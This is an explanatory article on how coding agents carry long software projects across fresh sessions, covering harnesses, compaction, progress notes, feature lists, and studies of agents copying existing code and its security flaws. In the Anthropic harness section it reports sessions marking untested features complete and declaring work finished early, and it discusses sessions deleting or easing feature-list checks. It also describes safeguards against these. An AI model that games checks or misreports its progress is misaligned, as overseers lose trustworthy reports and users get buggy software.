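# How coding agents resume long software projects from the state of the repository

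## Sessions, context windows and what survives between them

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model carry out a software task by opening and editing files, running commands and responding to the results. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex CLI, from OpenAI, are two widely used examples. Given a request such as "fix the login bug", the agent finds the relevant code, changes it and runs the tests. Jobs like that often take minutes, but building a whole application can take days and may span many separate conversations with the model. Each new conversation starts empty, so the agent continues the project from what earlier ones left on disk, which is mostly code and tests, along with a record of changes and perhaps some notes.

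### The model and the software around it

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex CLI. The software combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This can happen hundreds of times for a single user request before the model gives a final answer.

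A harness is the software around the model. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. A harness supplies the prompts and tools, checks permissions, loads stored notes and keeps the loop running. On long projects, it may also control when one conversation ends and the next begins.

Models process text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at one time. Bolin points out that this limit covers the model's output as well as its input. Current Claude models have windows of 1 million tokens, according to Anthropic's documentation, but reading files can use up that space much faster than the user's requests do. In the sample session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the user's request takes up 45 tokens and the first source file the agent reads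 takes up 2,400. A larger window doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model recalls what is in the window less accurately as the window fills.

A session is one run of an agent with one conversation, from the first prompt until the agent stops or someone clears the conversation. Claude Code keeps a transcript on disk, so a user can close the terminal and later resume the session with the old conversation restored. Typing /clear starts a new session even if the terminal stays open. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* instead uses "session" to mean the stored log of everything that happened, as distinct from the text in the model's context window.

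A fresh session, then, is one that starts with an empty conversation on a project that earlier sessions have changed.

### What a repository holds

A software project is usually kept in a repository, a folder that holds the project's files and their history. A program called git usually records that history as a series of commits. Each commit is a snapshot of the files at one moment, with a date, a short message from whoever made it and a link to the commit before. Comparing a commit with the one before it shows which lines changed.

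Most repositories also contain a test suite, a set of small programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with the expected ones. A test for a shopping basket might add two items at 5 euros each and check that the total is 10 euros. Each test passes or fails, so running the suite quickly shows which of the tested behaviours work.

The files and the conversation are independent of each other. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* illustrates this with Git branches, which are parallel versions of a project. If a user switches branches during a session, the agent immediately sees the new branch's files, but the conversation stays the same. If the user starts a new session instead, the files stay the same and the agent starts without the earlier conversation.

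### Three ways to carry on

The simplest way to continue long work is to keep the whole conversation. The harness resends every earlier message and tool result with each model call, so nothing is lost, but the prompt grows until it fills the context window.

Compaction replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary so that the same session can continue. Claude Code does this automatically near the context limit. Its summary keeps the user's requests, the main technical concepts, important code snippets, errors with their fixes, and pending tasks, but drops full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. The harness then supplements the summary by re-reading from disk up to five files that the session has read or edited, starting with the most recently modified. Codex CLI also adds an encrypted item that the user can't read, which Bolin says is supposed to preserve the model's "latent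 understanding" of the conversation. Any method of compaction requires choosing what to keep before knowing what later steps will need, and Anthropic warns that a harness can recover the discarded messages only if it stored them elsewhere.

Unlike compaction, a context reset clears the conversation entirely and starts a fresh session, usually with a written handover. Anthropic, describing its own harness for building applications, explains that a reset gives the next session a clean slate, which compaction can't, but the handover has to contain enough for that session to pick up the work. Resets also use extra tokens and time, and they make the harness more complicated.

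Many sessions start fresh without a planned reset. Anthropic advises users to clear the conversation when they switch to unrelated work, because old material leaves less room for the files they need next. A session in Anthropic's cloud starts from a new copy of the repository. A colleague who opens the same project with a different agent gets only the repository.

### Work artifacts and explicit memory

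A fresh session finds roughly two kinds of material, work artifacts and explicit memory. Work artifacts, such as code, tests and configuration, are made to do the project's job. Later sessions can read them, but the project would need them even if no later session did. Explicit memory is text written to inform later sessions. It includes progress notes, which log what earlier sessions did, what failed and what comes next, and instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session.

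Some harnesses also keep a memory store. In Claude Code, this is called auto memory and consists of notes the model writes for itself. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model is meant to skip anything it can work out from the codebase, such as architecture or file paths, and save information that isn't in the code or its history, such as deadlines, user preferences and decisions. The notes are stored on one machine, outside the repository, so colleagues and cloud sessions don't have access to them.

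Several things are both part of the work and notes for later readers. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes an Anthropic harness in which an initial agent expands a short request into a structured list of features, and later sessions build them one at a time. The list is a specification, which a human team might also write for its own use. But it also contains flags for the next session that record whether each feature passes its tests, as the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) explains. Commits similarly combine changed lines with a message for whoever reads the history later. Developers wrote such messages long before agents could read them.

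Even tests can serve both purposes. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) suggests giving the model a detailed test suite in place of a written specification. The suite then both checks the program and shows what remains to be built. The two groups are therefore best understood as describing why something exists, and one file can belong to both.

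### How each source reaches the model

Being on disk is not enough. A file influences a session only once its content, or some trace of it, enters the context window, and the route matters. Claude Code's arrangement, according to Anthropic's documentation, is as follows. (The system prompt is the block of standing instructions that the harness sends ahead of the conversation.)

| Source | When it enters | Form |
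|---|---|---|
| Project instruction file | Start of every session | User message, directly after the system prompt |
| Index of auto memory | Start of every session, up to 200 lines or 25 KB | Text added to the conversation |
| Git branch, status and recent commits | Start of every session | Block at the end of the system prompt |
| Detailed memory notes | When the model opens them | Tool output |
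| Progress notes and feature lists | When the model opens them | Tool output |
| Code, tests and configuration | When the model opens them | Tool output |
| Test results | When the model runs the tests | Tool output |

Codex CLI treats instruction files similarly. It reads AGENTS.md before doing any work and assembles the instructions once per run, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*.

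An instruction file therefore has two advantages over code. First, it is certain to be in the context window, whereas a session opens only a handful of the thousands of source files a repository may hold. Harness makers often prescribe a start-up routine so that the progress notes are among the files opened. Second, an instruction file has higher status. Claude Code introduces it with a statement that these instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior", as quoted in Xu and Wu (2026), *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. Code reaches the model without such an introduction, as tool output, which developers train models to rank below instructions.

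The same text can reach the model by different routes depending on the setup, and a single line in CLAUDE.md can determine whether it counts as an instruction. If that line imports a file of progress notes, Claude Code loads the notes along with the instructions. If the line is only an instruction to read the file, the notes arrive as tool output, and only if the model opens the file.

### A formula for what a session does

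Write W for the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed; p for the prompt, meaning everything the harness puts in front of the model unasked, including instruction files; and F for the files and command results that the session reads as it goes. The probability that a fresh session takes some action a is then

P(a | W, p, F)

and for a continued session, with conversation C, it is

P(a | W, p, F, C).

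The formula is simple because no hidden channel connects a fresh session to earlier ones. According to Bolin, Codex CLI has to include the full history in each request because the server keeps nothing between calls. Compaction replaces C with a summary of C. A context reset removes C, and the written handover becomes part of F, or of p if the harness pastes it in.

The model chooses most of F in the formula, partly based on what it has already read, so one file can affect a session by leading it to another file. W appears in both lines of the formula. Two sessions of the same model may therefore make the same choice simply because that model tends to make it, even if nothing in the repository influenced the choice, so agreement between sessions is weak evidence that an artifact had any effect.

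### Measuring how strongly an artifact steers

The way around this is to change the artifact and see what happens. How strongly an artifact steers is the change in the share of runs making a given choice when only that artifact is altered. If x and x′ are two versions of it,

steering = share of runs choosing a with x − share of runs choosing a with x′.

In an invented example, a web shop's order module can store the time of each order as a readable date or a count of seconds, and both work. An experimenter prepares two repositories that differ only in which format the module uses, and runs 50 fresh sessions on each with the task of recording when a customer cancels. If the existing code uses seconds, 41 of the 50 sessions (82%) store the cancellation time in seconds, compared with 9 of 50 (18%) if it uses dates. The existing code therefore shifts this choice by 64 percentage points.

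Now the experimenter adds one line to the progress notes in the repository with dates: "store times as seconds". Suppose 29 of 50 sessions (58%) then use seconds, which is 40 points above the same 18%. In this made-up project, the code has a larger effect than the note, but many sessions still follow the note and depart from the existing code.

The 82% is meaningful only relative to the comparison group. If all the sessions in that group had used seconds anyway, the 82% would not have shown that the artifact influenced sessions to use seconds. The measure also has a ceiling, since an artifact that favours what 95% of sessions already do can add at most 5 points. With 50 runs in each group, the 95% margin of error around the 64-point difference is about 15 points in either direction.

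The hardest condition to meet is that only the code changes. If the order module switches from dates to seconds, any test that checks for a date fails, which gives the session a second signal. The experimenter has to rewrite that test as well, so the result measures the combined effect of the code and the test.

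## What a fresh session reads before it starts work

Engineers who run agents on long projects usually start a fresh session with a prompt that lists the files to read first, rather than letting it explore the repository on its own. The prompt often also lists checks to run before the session changes any code. Several people and companies have published similar routines since mid-2025.

### The Ralph loop

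One of the simplest comes from the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, who named it after a character in *The Simpsons*. Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, dates the post to July 2025. In its purest form, Ralph is one line of shell script:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

This loop sends the text of PROMPT.md to Claude Code, waits for the session to end and starts another, until someone stops it. Every session starts with an empty conversation and the same prompt, unless Huntley has edited the prompt to correct a recurring mistake. The repository is different each time because the previous session changed the code, updated some notes and committed the result.

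Huntley used the loop to build a new programming language called CURSED. He first discussed the requirements with the agent at length and then had it write specifications, one per file. The loop's prompt directs each session to these specifications and to fix_plan.md, a list of missing or broken parts in order of priority. Another file, AGENT.md, explains how to build and run the project. In each session, the agent picks the most important item in the plan and searches the code in case an earlier session has already built it. If it's missing, the agent writes it, runs the relevant tests, updates the plan and commits.

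Huntley insists on one item per session because results get worse as the context window fills, and he counts on only about 170,000 tokens of it. He allows more items as a project matures, and the later CURSED prompt specifies ten. Reloading the specifications for every session uses tokens, but Huntley told LinearB that he keeps sessions small so that compaction never happens. Dex similarly argues that an official Ralph plugin, which Anthropic released in December 2025, treats Ralph as a way to run forever, when the point is to split work into small pieces with separate context windows.

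Huntley deletes the plan file when its list runs out or the work goes off track, then runs a planning session that compares the code with the specifications and writes a new list. In his planning prompt, he warns the model that the existing plan may be wrong. Most of the plan can be recovered from the code and the specifications, so keeping it mainly saves each session from repeating the comparison.

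Reasons are harder to recover. Huntley has each session write a note next to any new test explaining why it matters, because later sessions won't have that reasoning in their context windows. He finds this helps the model decide whether to fix, change or delete a failing test.

The loop also goes wrong because each session starts with no memory. If the agent's search misses an existing feature, the agent builds a second version. Huntley calls this unpredictability the loop's Achilles' heel, and he counters it with a line in the prompt telling the agent not to assume that something is missing. An error in a shared file is worse, because every session reads it. The CURSED specification gave one keyword two conflicting uses, and Huntley noticed only after a month of partly wasted work. Some mornings he found code that didn't compile, and had to reset the repository to an earlier commit or write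 new prompts to rescue it.

Huntley recommends Ralph only for new projects, where he expects it to get about 90% of the way, and says he would never use it on an existing codebase. Dex did run a loop on an existing codebase, a messy web frontend, for six hours to make it follow a document of coding standards. The team liked most of the result, but other changes soon conflicted with it and they never merged it. In another trial, one loop wrote specifications from a half-page description and a second loop built the program from them. Dex hadn't read the specifications, and both they and the program turned out to be far from what he wanted.

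### Anthropic's harness of November 2025

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) begins by describing a similar loop. Even Claude Opus 4.5, running in this loop across many context windows, failed to build a production-quality web application when given only a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai".

Anthropic describes two main patterns of failure. First, a session would try to build the whole application at once and run out of context partway through. The next session had to guess what had happened from a half-built, undocumented feature, and spent much of its time getting the basic application working again. Second, later in a project, a session would see that earlier ones had made progress and declare the job finished. Sessions also marked features as complete without testing them properly. They might run small tests or send requests to the server,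 but miss that a feature didn't work for users.

The remedy is to give the first session a different initial user prompt from the later ones. Anthropic calls the first session an "initializer agent" and the later ones "coding agents", but they all use the same system prompt, tools and harness.

In the first session, the agent prepares the repository for later sessions. It writes init.sh, a script that starts the application, and claude-progress.txt, a file of progress notes. It also expands the user's request into feature_list.json, which had over 200 entries for the claude.ai clone, and makes the first commit. Each entry has a category, a description, steps for checking the feature and a "passes" field that starts as false. The entry for the "New Chat" button, for example, has five steps, from opening the main interface to checking that the new conversation appears in the sidebar.

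The list addresses both main failures. If the application looks impressive but the list still has, say, 120 entries marked false, it is harder for a session to conclude that the work is done. Because the session is prompted to work on one feature at a time, it also doesn't have to fit the whole application into one context window.

This only works if the list stays intact. Otherwise, a session could appear to finish the project by deleting difficult entries or making their checks easier. Anthropic's prompt therefore allows coding sessions to change only the "passes" field, and warns strongly that removing or editing tests is unacceptable because it could lead to missing or buggy features. Anthropic also chose JSON, a strict format for structured data, after finding that the model was more likely to inappropriately change or overwrite the file when it was in Markdown, the lightly formatted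 text that most notes use.

Both protections depend on the model's cooperation, but some other harnesses enforce the rule in software. Bernstein, an open-source tool for running coding agents, stores a hash (a short code computed from the contents) of its feature list. If an agent edits the list directly, the hash no longer matches, and the tool reports tampering the next time it loads the file. The online course WalkingLabs recommends that agents only request a status change, and that the harness run the feature's check and decide whether to mark the feature as passing. This also makes it harder to mark an untested feature as done, which a rule about editing only one field can't prevent.

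Anthropic gave Claude a tool that operates a web browser and told it to test features the way a user would. Anthropic reports a dramatic improvement, because Claude could find bugs that weren't apparent from the code. But Claude couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes through the tool, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

At the end of each session, the agent commits its changes with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress notes. It should leave the code in a state that a developer could build on without cleaning it up first. If a change turns out badly, the agent can use git to return to a working version.

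### One session start, step by step

Anthropic's post includes the opening of a typical session on the claude.ai clone. If the next unfinished feature in the list is file upload, each step in that opening could confirm the choice to work on it or change that choice.

1. **`pwd`** prints the current folder. The prompt allows edits only inside it, so this step keeps the session in the right project but has no effect on which feature comes next.

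2. **Reading `claude-progress.txt`** shows what earlier sessions did. If the last one left theme switching half finished, the new session has a reason to complete that first. The notes can also change the method and leave the task alone. MindStudio, a software company, describes progress files from Anthropic's work on scientific computing that record which approaches failed and why, so that a new session doesn't repeat them.

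3. **Reading `feature_list.json`** supplies the candidates. The prompt asks for the highest-priority feature that doesn't yet pass, but the sample entry has no priority field, so the session has to go by the order of the list or its own judgement. If an earlier session wrongly marked file upload as passing, the feature drops out of the candidates, and later sessions have little reason to return to it.

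4. **`git log --oneline -20`** lists the last 20 commits, one line each. This can fill gaps in the notes, for instance if a session committed part of the upload feature but ended before writing its summary. The list shows commit messages only, so the session has to open a commit to see what changed.

5. **Running `init.sh`** starts the application. Earlier sessions used up time and tokens working out how to do this. If the script fails, getting the application to run becomes the first task.

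6. **A basic test** opens a new chat, sends a message and checks for a reply. If no reply comes, the session repairs the chat before it works on file upload. Anthropic argues that building a new feature on a broken application would probably make the problem worse.

The session thus chooses its work from the feature list, may reorder the options based on the notes and commit log, and fixes a failed check before starting any of them. WalkingLabs' *Coding Agent Startup Flow* prescribes nearly the same sequence and explicitly says to fix a failed basic test first. It also says the session should stay with its chosen feature until it has verified that the feature works or recorded that it is blocked.

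The prompt makes it very likely that a session reads all of this material, but it doesn't determine how much weight the model gives each source when they conflict.

### Long projects at OpenAI and Cursor

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a team at OpenAI built over five months without writing any code by hand. Codex wrote about a million lines, and the team, which grew from three engineers to seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The engineers chose the tasks and gave them to Codex as prompts, so what a session read at the start affected how it did a task more than which task it did.

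The team first tried putting all its guidance into one large AGENTS.md. The file took up space needed for the task and the code, and the important rules didn't stand out among so many others. It also went out of date quickly, and the team had no easy way to check it. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works as a table of contents for a folder of documents, including designs, product specifications and plans. Plans for complex work contain a log of progress and decisions, and they stay in the repository after the work is complete.

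Automated checks confirm that these documents are up to date and link to each other correctly. An agent also runs regularly to find documents that no longer match the code and propose corrections. Lopopolo adds that if the team agrees on a design in a chat thread, someone has to record that decision in the repository before Codex can follow it.

OpenAI's template for execution plans applies the same principle to a single file. Its opening, reproduced in the bookmark collection *AI Prompts, Patterns, and Rules*, tells the plan's author to write for a complete beginner who has only the current files and the plan, with no memory of earlier plans. *The ExecPlan Pattern* (Vaughan, 2026) suggests one such file for tasks of up to eight hours and four files for longer ones: the request, the plan, the instructions for carrying it out and a record of progress. One Codex run with the four-file version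 lasted 25 hours and used about 13 million tokens. After every milestone, the agent had to run the tests and several other automatic checks before it continued.

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, used hundreds of agents in an attempt to build a web browser from scratch. The agents wrote over a million lines of code in close to a week. At first, they all used a shared file to see what others were doing and claim tasks. Each agent had to lock the file before changing it, and agents often held the lock too long or failed to release it. Even without locks, agents chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the difficult parts of the browser.

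Cursor then divided the work between planners, which explore the code and create tasks, and workers, which complete them. Lin describes the final version in *Towards self-driving codebases*. Each worker gets its own copy of the repository and one task, with no information about the wider system. When it finishes, it writes a handover covering what it did, any departures from the plan, and its findings and concerns. The harness sends this to the planner as a message, so the planner receives it without having to look for a file. The agents also had a scratchpad file, which Cursor told them to rewrite frequently rather than just add to, so that old notes wouldn't misdirect later work.

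Lin's experience also suggests that a model given a list of features tends to concentrate on those and neglect whatever the list leaves out. For larger tasks, Lin therefore advises against a "checkbox mentality" and prefers to explain the intent in detail. But broad instructions also caused problems when Cursor asked agents to implement the browser's specifications. Some agents worked extensively on features that few web pages use. They also paid too little attention to speed until Cursor added explicit instructions and time limits.

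Anthropic tries to avoid this with a list of 200 features meant to cover everything the application should do. Such a list is easier to write for a clone of an existing product than for a new one, where nobody can list all the features at the start.

### What these projects measured

Most of the figures in these accounts describe output or running time. For example, Cursor's system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, and OpenAI's team estimates that it took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand. The figures show that agents can keep working on a large repository for days or months, but they don't measure how much the notes, plans or start-up checks contributed. Anthropic gives no numbers for the advantage of JSON over Markdown or for the effect of browser testing.

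Cursor reports that 20 agents sharing a locked file got through only as much work as one to three would have, and spent most of their time waiting. This is evidence against sharing notes this way among simultaneous agents, but it has little bearing on sessions that run one after another. Cursor's *Introducing Long-running Agents* reports that in testing, its long-running agents produced substantially larger pull requests than other agents, with comparable merge rates. Long-running agents differ from ordinary ones in several ways, including checking each other's work, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a plan file.

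The closest thing to an experiment is in Anthropic's 2026 follow-up to its November post. An engineer asked both a single agent and a new harness, each using Opus 4.5, to build a program for making retro video games. In the harness, a planner expanded the one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator tested it in a browser. The single agent produced an editor that looked reasonable, but characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. In the harness's version, the engineer could play the game, although a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

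The comparison used one run of each, and the harness cost over 20 times as much. The harness also changed several things at once, so the better result could have come from the specification, the separate tester or the additional work. More importantly, the harness ran as one continuous session with compaction, so the comparison doesn't show how well a session can start from files alone.

### How the routine stands with newer models

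Anthropic warns that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do alone, and that these go out of date as models improve. Its own harness, for example, originally used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and started a fresh session for each stretch of work, partly because that model tended to wrap up early near its context limit. The engineer no longer needed the fresh starts with Opus 4.5, or the one-feature-at-a-time rule with Opus 4.6. In a later test, Opus 4.6 built a music production program and worked coherently for over two hours without dividing the job into separate features.

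Two of the old problems remained. Without the planner, the model attempted too little and produced an application with fewer features. It also left parts unfinished that looked complete. In the music program, the evaluator found a record button that switched on and off but didn't capture sound. A written list of what the program should do and an independent check that it does so were therefore still useful, even when the rule about working on one feature at a time wasn't.

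OpenAI's products have also made it easier to keep one long task going. In Codex's Goal Mode, the user sets an objective and a condition for success, then leaves the agent to work for hours. According to Kim's *Codex Goal Mode*, the feature left its experimental stage in May 2026. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* (2026) recommends keeping important projects in durable threads, which are conversations that a user returns to over time, but notes that these may cost more to run than a short, fresh thread.

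The most recent advice, OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6.2 Astra (one of its strongest models in late 2026), covers another way a session can stop early. OpenAI says the model may suggest next steps and wait for approval when a request leaves the user's aim unclear. For longer tasks, OpenAI suggests letting it make reasonable assumptions and continue. In an unattended loop like Ralph, nobody is there to approve, so a session that stops to ask makes no further progress. A plan with clear priorities should make this less likely, though OpenAI's guidance includes no test of that.

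## How existing code shapes what a fresh session writes

Even when a session knows its task, there is usually more than one way to write code that works. For example, a web application can send a record's identifier as the number `1` or as the text `"1"`, and the request may not specify which. A developer would normally check what the rest of the program does and do the same. A precedent is an approach that existing code already uses and a new change could copy.

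*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly precedents affect coding agents. The researchers ran 5,625 trials, each a fresh session on its own copy of a repository, with four agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI. About 4,000 of the trials used a small task manager that they built in Flask, a Python framework for web applications. It has six endpoints (addresses at which it accepts requests), each in its own file. Three create, update and list tasks, and the other three do the same for projects. The agent has to add a seventh, which returns a single task.

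The researchers picked six details of this job that an agent could implement in either of two ways, such as using numbers or text for identifiers. The tests, which the agent never sees, accept both versions. A separate program inspects the code to see which version the agent chose. The adoption rate is the share of sessions that chose a given version, excluding the few whose code the program couldn't classify.

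### Defaults when there is nothing to copy

The researchers first deleted all six endpoints, so the repository held no examples, and ran each agent 15 times on each of the six choices. In 359 of the 360 sessions, the agent chose the same option as the other sessions facing that choice. The exception was a Sonnet session that didn't use a lookup table to turn priorities into labels. All 60 sessions on identifiers returned numbers.

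Zhu and colleagues point out that each default is the most direct way to write the code in Python and Flask. For example, the database already stores identifiers as numbers, so returning them as text takes an extra conversion. The defaults therefore partly reflect what remained in the repository. Other defaults are harder to explain by convenience. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) found that the models of the time strongly preferred Python for new projects, even when a faster language such as C++ or Rust would have suited the job better.

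Because the defaults are this uniform, agreement between sessions isn't evidence that the later one copied the earlier one's code. A test of whether sessions follow existing code therefore needs existing code that differs from what they would write by default.

### Rewriting the existing code

In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues restored the six endpoints and rewrote only the detail under study. The prompt asked the agent to follow the conventions of the existing code, without naming the choice. When all six files used the non-default option, the agent followed them in 359 of 360 sessions. The number of sessions that used text identifiers rose from 0 of 60 to 60 of 60, a steering effect of 100 percentage points.

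The researchers then mixed the two versions to find out how many files it takes to change an agent's choice, and whether the task files, which belong to the same resource as the new endpoint, influence that choice more than the project files do. Each cell in the table shows how many of 60 sessions (59 in the first cell) used the alternative, with the four agents pooled. Files not named in the column heading use the baseline.

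| Choice | Baseline | Alternative | One task file | Two task files | Three task files | Three project files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | `1` | `"1"` | 13 | 49 | 60 | 0 |
| Field names | `project_id` | `projectId` | 7 | 36 | 60 | 0 |
| Response format | Plain object | Object inside `data` | 0 | 4 | 47 | 0 |
| True/false names | `completed` | `is_completed` | 0 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| Missing record | Return the error directly | Raise it for a central handler | 27 | 42 | 60 | 6 |
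| Priority labels | `if`/`elif` chain | Lookup table | 27 | 43 | 60 | 7 |
| All six | | | 74 (21%) | 175 (49%) | 347 (96%) | 13 (4%) |

In the last two columns, three of the repository's files use the alternative and three use the baseline. The agents chose the same version as the task files in 347 of 360 sessions when those files used the alternative, and in 347 of 360 when they used the baseline. Since the number of files was equal, the agents' choice depended on which files used each version.

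Sonnet followed the task files in all 45 sessions where some project files used text identifiers, even though those project files were in its context every time. In 22 of these sessions, it explicitly discussed the conflict. The task files are both more closely related to the new endpoint and in a different place in the repository, and the experiment can't show which of these differences explains the choice.

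The averages for one and two files may overstate copying, because the alternative for priority labels is also the agents' default. Without priority labels, those averages fall to 16% and 44%, while the average for three files stays at 96%. The effect of examples also varies widely between choices. One example was often enough to change how an agent handled errors, but agents hardly ever put `is_` in front of a name, even with examples in two of the three task files.

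All 13 sessions that didn't follow three task files involved the response format and used Claude models. Sonnet adopted the alternative format in 8 of 15 sessions and Opus in 9 of 15. When the project files also used that format, each model adopted it in all 15 sessions. So related code elsewhere in the repository can reinforce a precedent, though it almost never overrides one.

### Which file holds the example

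In these mixed conditions, the researchers always put a single example in the same place, which for identifiers was the file that lists tasks. They then moved the example to see whether its location mattered.

When only one existing file used text identifiers, Sonnet used them in 10 of 15 sessions if that was the list file, 3 if it was the update file, and 1 if it was the create file. GPT-6 Sol did not follow a single example in any of the files. With two examples, it used text identifiers in none of 15 sessions when the examples were in the create and update files, but in all 15 when they were in the update and list files. Placement had no clear effect on Opus.

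For field names, the location of the examples mattered more than their number. One example in the list file led Sonnet to use the alternative in 11 of 15 sessions, while two examples in the other files had no effect. The 21% average for one file would therefore probably have been lower if the researchers had picked the file at random.

Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the list file matters so much. Agents may copy from it because it is the only one of the three that just retrieves tasks, as the new endpoint does. The study tested placement only in one small application, with four combinations of agent and choice, so other projects may have a different influential file or none.

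The position of an example already mattered in older tools that complete code as a developer types. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) inserted faulty code as a comment, which the program doesn't run, near the place where the tool had to write. In GitHub Copilot, this raised the number of defects by 5% to 13% when the comment came before that place and by 44% to 58% when it came after. Cursor showed no such pattern with the same two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the difference must come from how each tool prepares the prompt. The differences between agents in the newer experiment may similarly be due to the harness as much as the model.

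### Overriding precedent with a rule or an example

In the third stage, the researchers made all the existing code follow one convention and then asked for a different one. For identifiers, all six files used numbers, and the researchers asked for text. They tested identifier type and response format with Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol, and counted a session as a success if its code passed the hidden tests and used the requested convention.

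| What the task description contained | Successes out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the choice | 0 |
| A code example using the target | 38 |
| A written rule | 59 |
| Both | 60 |

The example line of code in the prompt worked every time for GPT-6 Sol. For Sonnet, it worked in 8 of 15 sessions on the response format and in none on identifiers. This is odd, because Sonnet had been the agent most easily influenced by a single file with text identifiers. A line of code in the prompt evidently doesn't have the same effect as the same line in the file an agent is imitating, at least when all six files follow a different convention.

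Some of the written rule's advantage over the example may come from a sentence giving the rule precedence over the existing code. The rule included that sentence as well as naming the target, while the example came with no such statement. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a rule consisting only of "use text identifiers", or an example labelled as taking priority.

Anthropic offers users a prompt that asks Claude Code to study how one part of the program works, such as the code that receives notifications from GitHub, and then build a similar part for Stripe, a payment service, in the same way. This lets the user choose which existing code the agent will take as its model.

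A rule worked as well in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md as it did in the task description. In a separate set of trials, the researchers put it in one of those files, and all 60 sessions followed it. A team can therefore change how new code is written without rewriting the old code first. This works only while the file is up to date, since Xu and Wu found that agents may follow an outdated instruction file rather than the code.

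### Whether agents copy without being asked to

The second-stage prompt included an instruction to follow existing conventions, so an agent that ignored six consistent files would have been disobeying it. That makes the 359 of 360 result less surprising. For long projects, it matters whether agents behave the same way when the prompt doesn't mention conventions.

In the first row of the third-stage table, the agents used numbers for identifiers, as the existing code did. The task gave no guidance on the choice. Numbers are also the default, so the agents would presumably have used them in a repository with no examples, and this row can't be used to tell whether the existing code influenced them.

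The trials in four existing open-source web applications, written in Python, Go and TypeScript, are better evidence. For each choice, Zhu and colleagues rewrote the existing endpoints to use one of two options, then asked agents for a new endpoint without saying which option to use. The first choice was whether to handle an error directly or pass it to a central handler. All 945 new endpoints that worked and could be classified matched the existing code for the same resource, and changing the code for a different resource had no effect. In half of the conditions, matching it meant using a central handler, which agents never did by default in the Flask application.

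The second choice, tested with two agents, was whether to wrap the response object inside `data`. When the existing endpoints returned a plain object, none of the 207 working results wrapped it. When the existing endpoints did wrap it, 148 of 210 new endpoints (70%) did too, although the agents had not been asked to follow the existing format. GPT-6 Sol followed it in 94 of 105 sessions and Sonnet in 54 of 105. Sonnet's results varied widely by repository. It followed the format in all 30 sessions in the TypeScript application and in none of the 30 in the Go one.

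A rule in the instruction file again changed the outcome. When every existing endpoint for the resource returned a plain object, 117 of 120 sessions with the rule used the wrapped format and passed the tests, compared with 0 of 120 without it.

Even in these trials, an instruction to follow conventions may have come from outside the task. OpenAI's prompt text for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, includes an instruction to follow existing patterns, helpers and naming, and to state a reason for any departure. If a harness sends text like this with every request, the agent has an instruction to conform even when the user doesn't give one. A habit that looks spontaneous would then be partly a result of the prompt, p in the formula P(a | W, p, F). This makes little difference to someone using the product, but it means another harness could produce different results with the same model.

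### Copying security flaws

A shared style is usually an advantage, but existing code also contains mistakes. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents copy those mistakes too, and separately varied the instruction about existing code.

In their first experiment, the researchers placed a new web application next to up to five finished ones. The new application didn't depend on the others, so the agent had no need to read them. The researchers compared secure neighbours, insecure ones and none, across 96 tasks and three agents. When the agents were given no instruction about the neighbours, insecure ones lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

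The second experiment used five real projects in C and C++, languages in which a small oversight can let an attacker crash a program or take it over. The researchers removed a piece of code and asked the agent to write it again, while similar code elsewhere in the project either had or lacked the relevant safeguard. In one task from OpenSC, a program for smart cards, the agent had to build a file path, and a nearby file did nearly the same thing. GPT-5.6 Sol checked that the path would fit into the available memory if the nearby code did, and left out the check if the nearby code lacked it.

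Across 20 pairs of tasks, the agents' share of secure results averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when the nearby code was insecure than when it was secure. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points across the five agents and was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose share fell from 91% to 42%. No task had a version without similar code, so the gap combines the harm from insecure examples with the help from secure ones.

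These gaps appeared without any instruction to copy. When the researchers told agents to follow the repository's structure and style, the gaps grew to between 39 and 55 points. The instruction therefore strengthens copying that happens anyway, which suggests that the second-stage results of Zhu and colleagues would be somewhat lower with a neutral prompt but would not disappear.

Telling agents to be careful with existing code, or to follow good security practice, helped only in part and left gaps of 11 to 32 points. In the web applications, agents warned about existing code also benefited less from secure neighbours than agents told to follow the neighbours' style. The warning seems to have made agents rely less on all existing code rather than only the bad parts. Huang and colleagues found a similarly limited effect with the older tools, where an instruction to ignore the commented-out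 code reduced defects by at most 22%.

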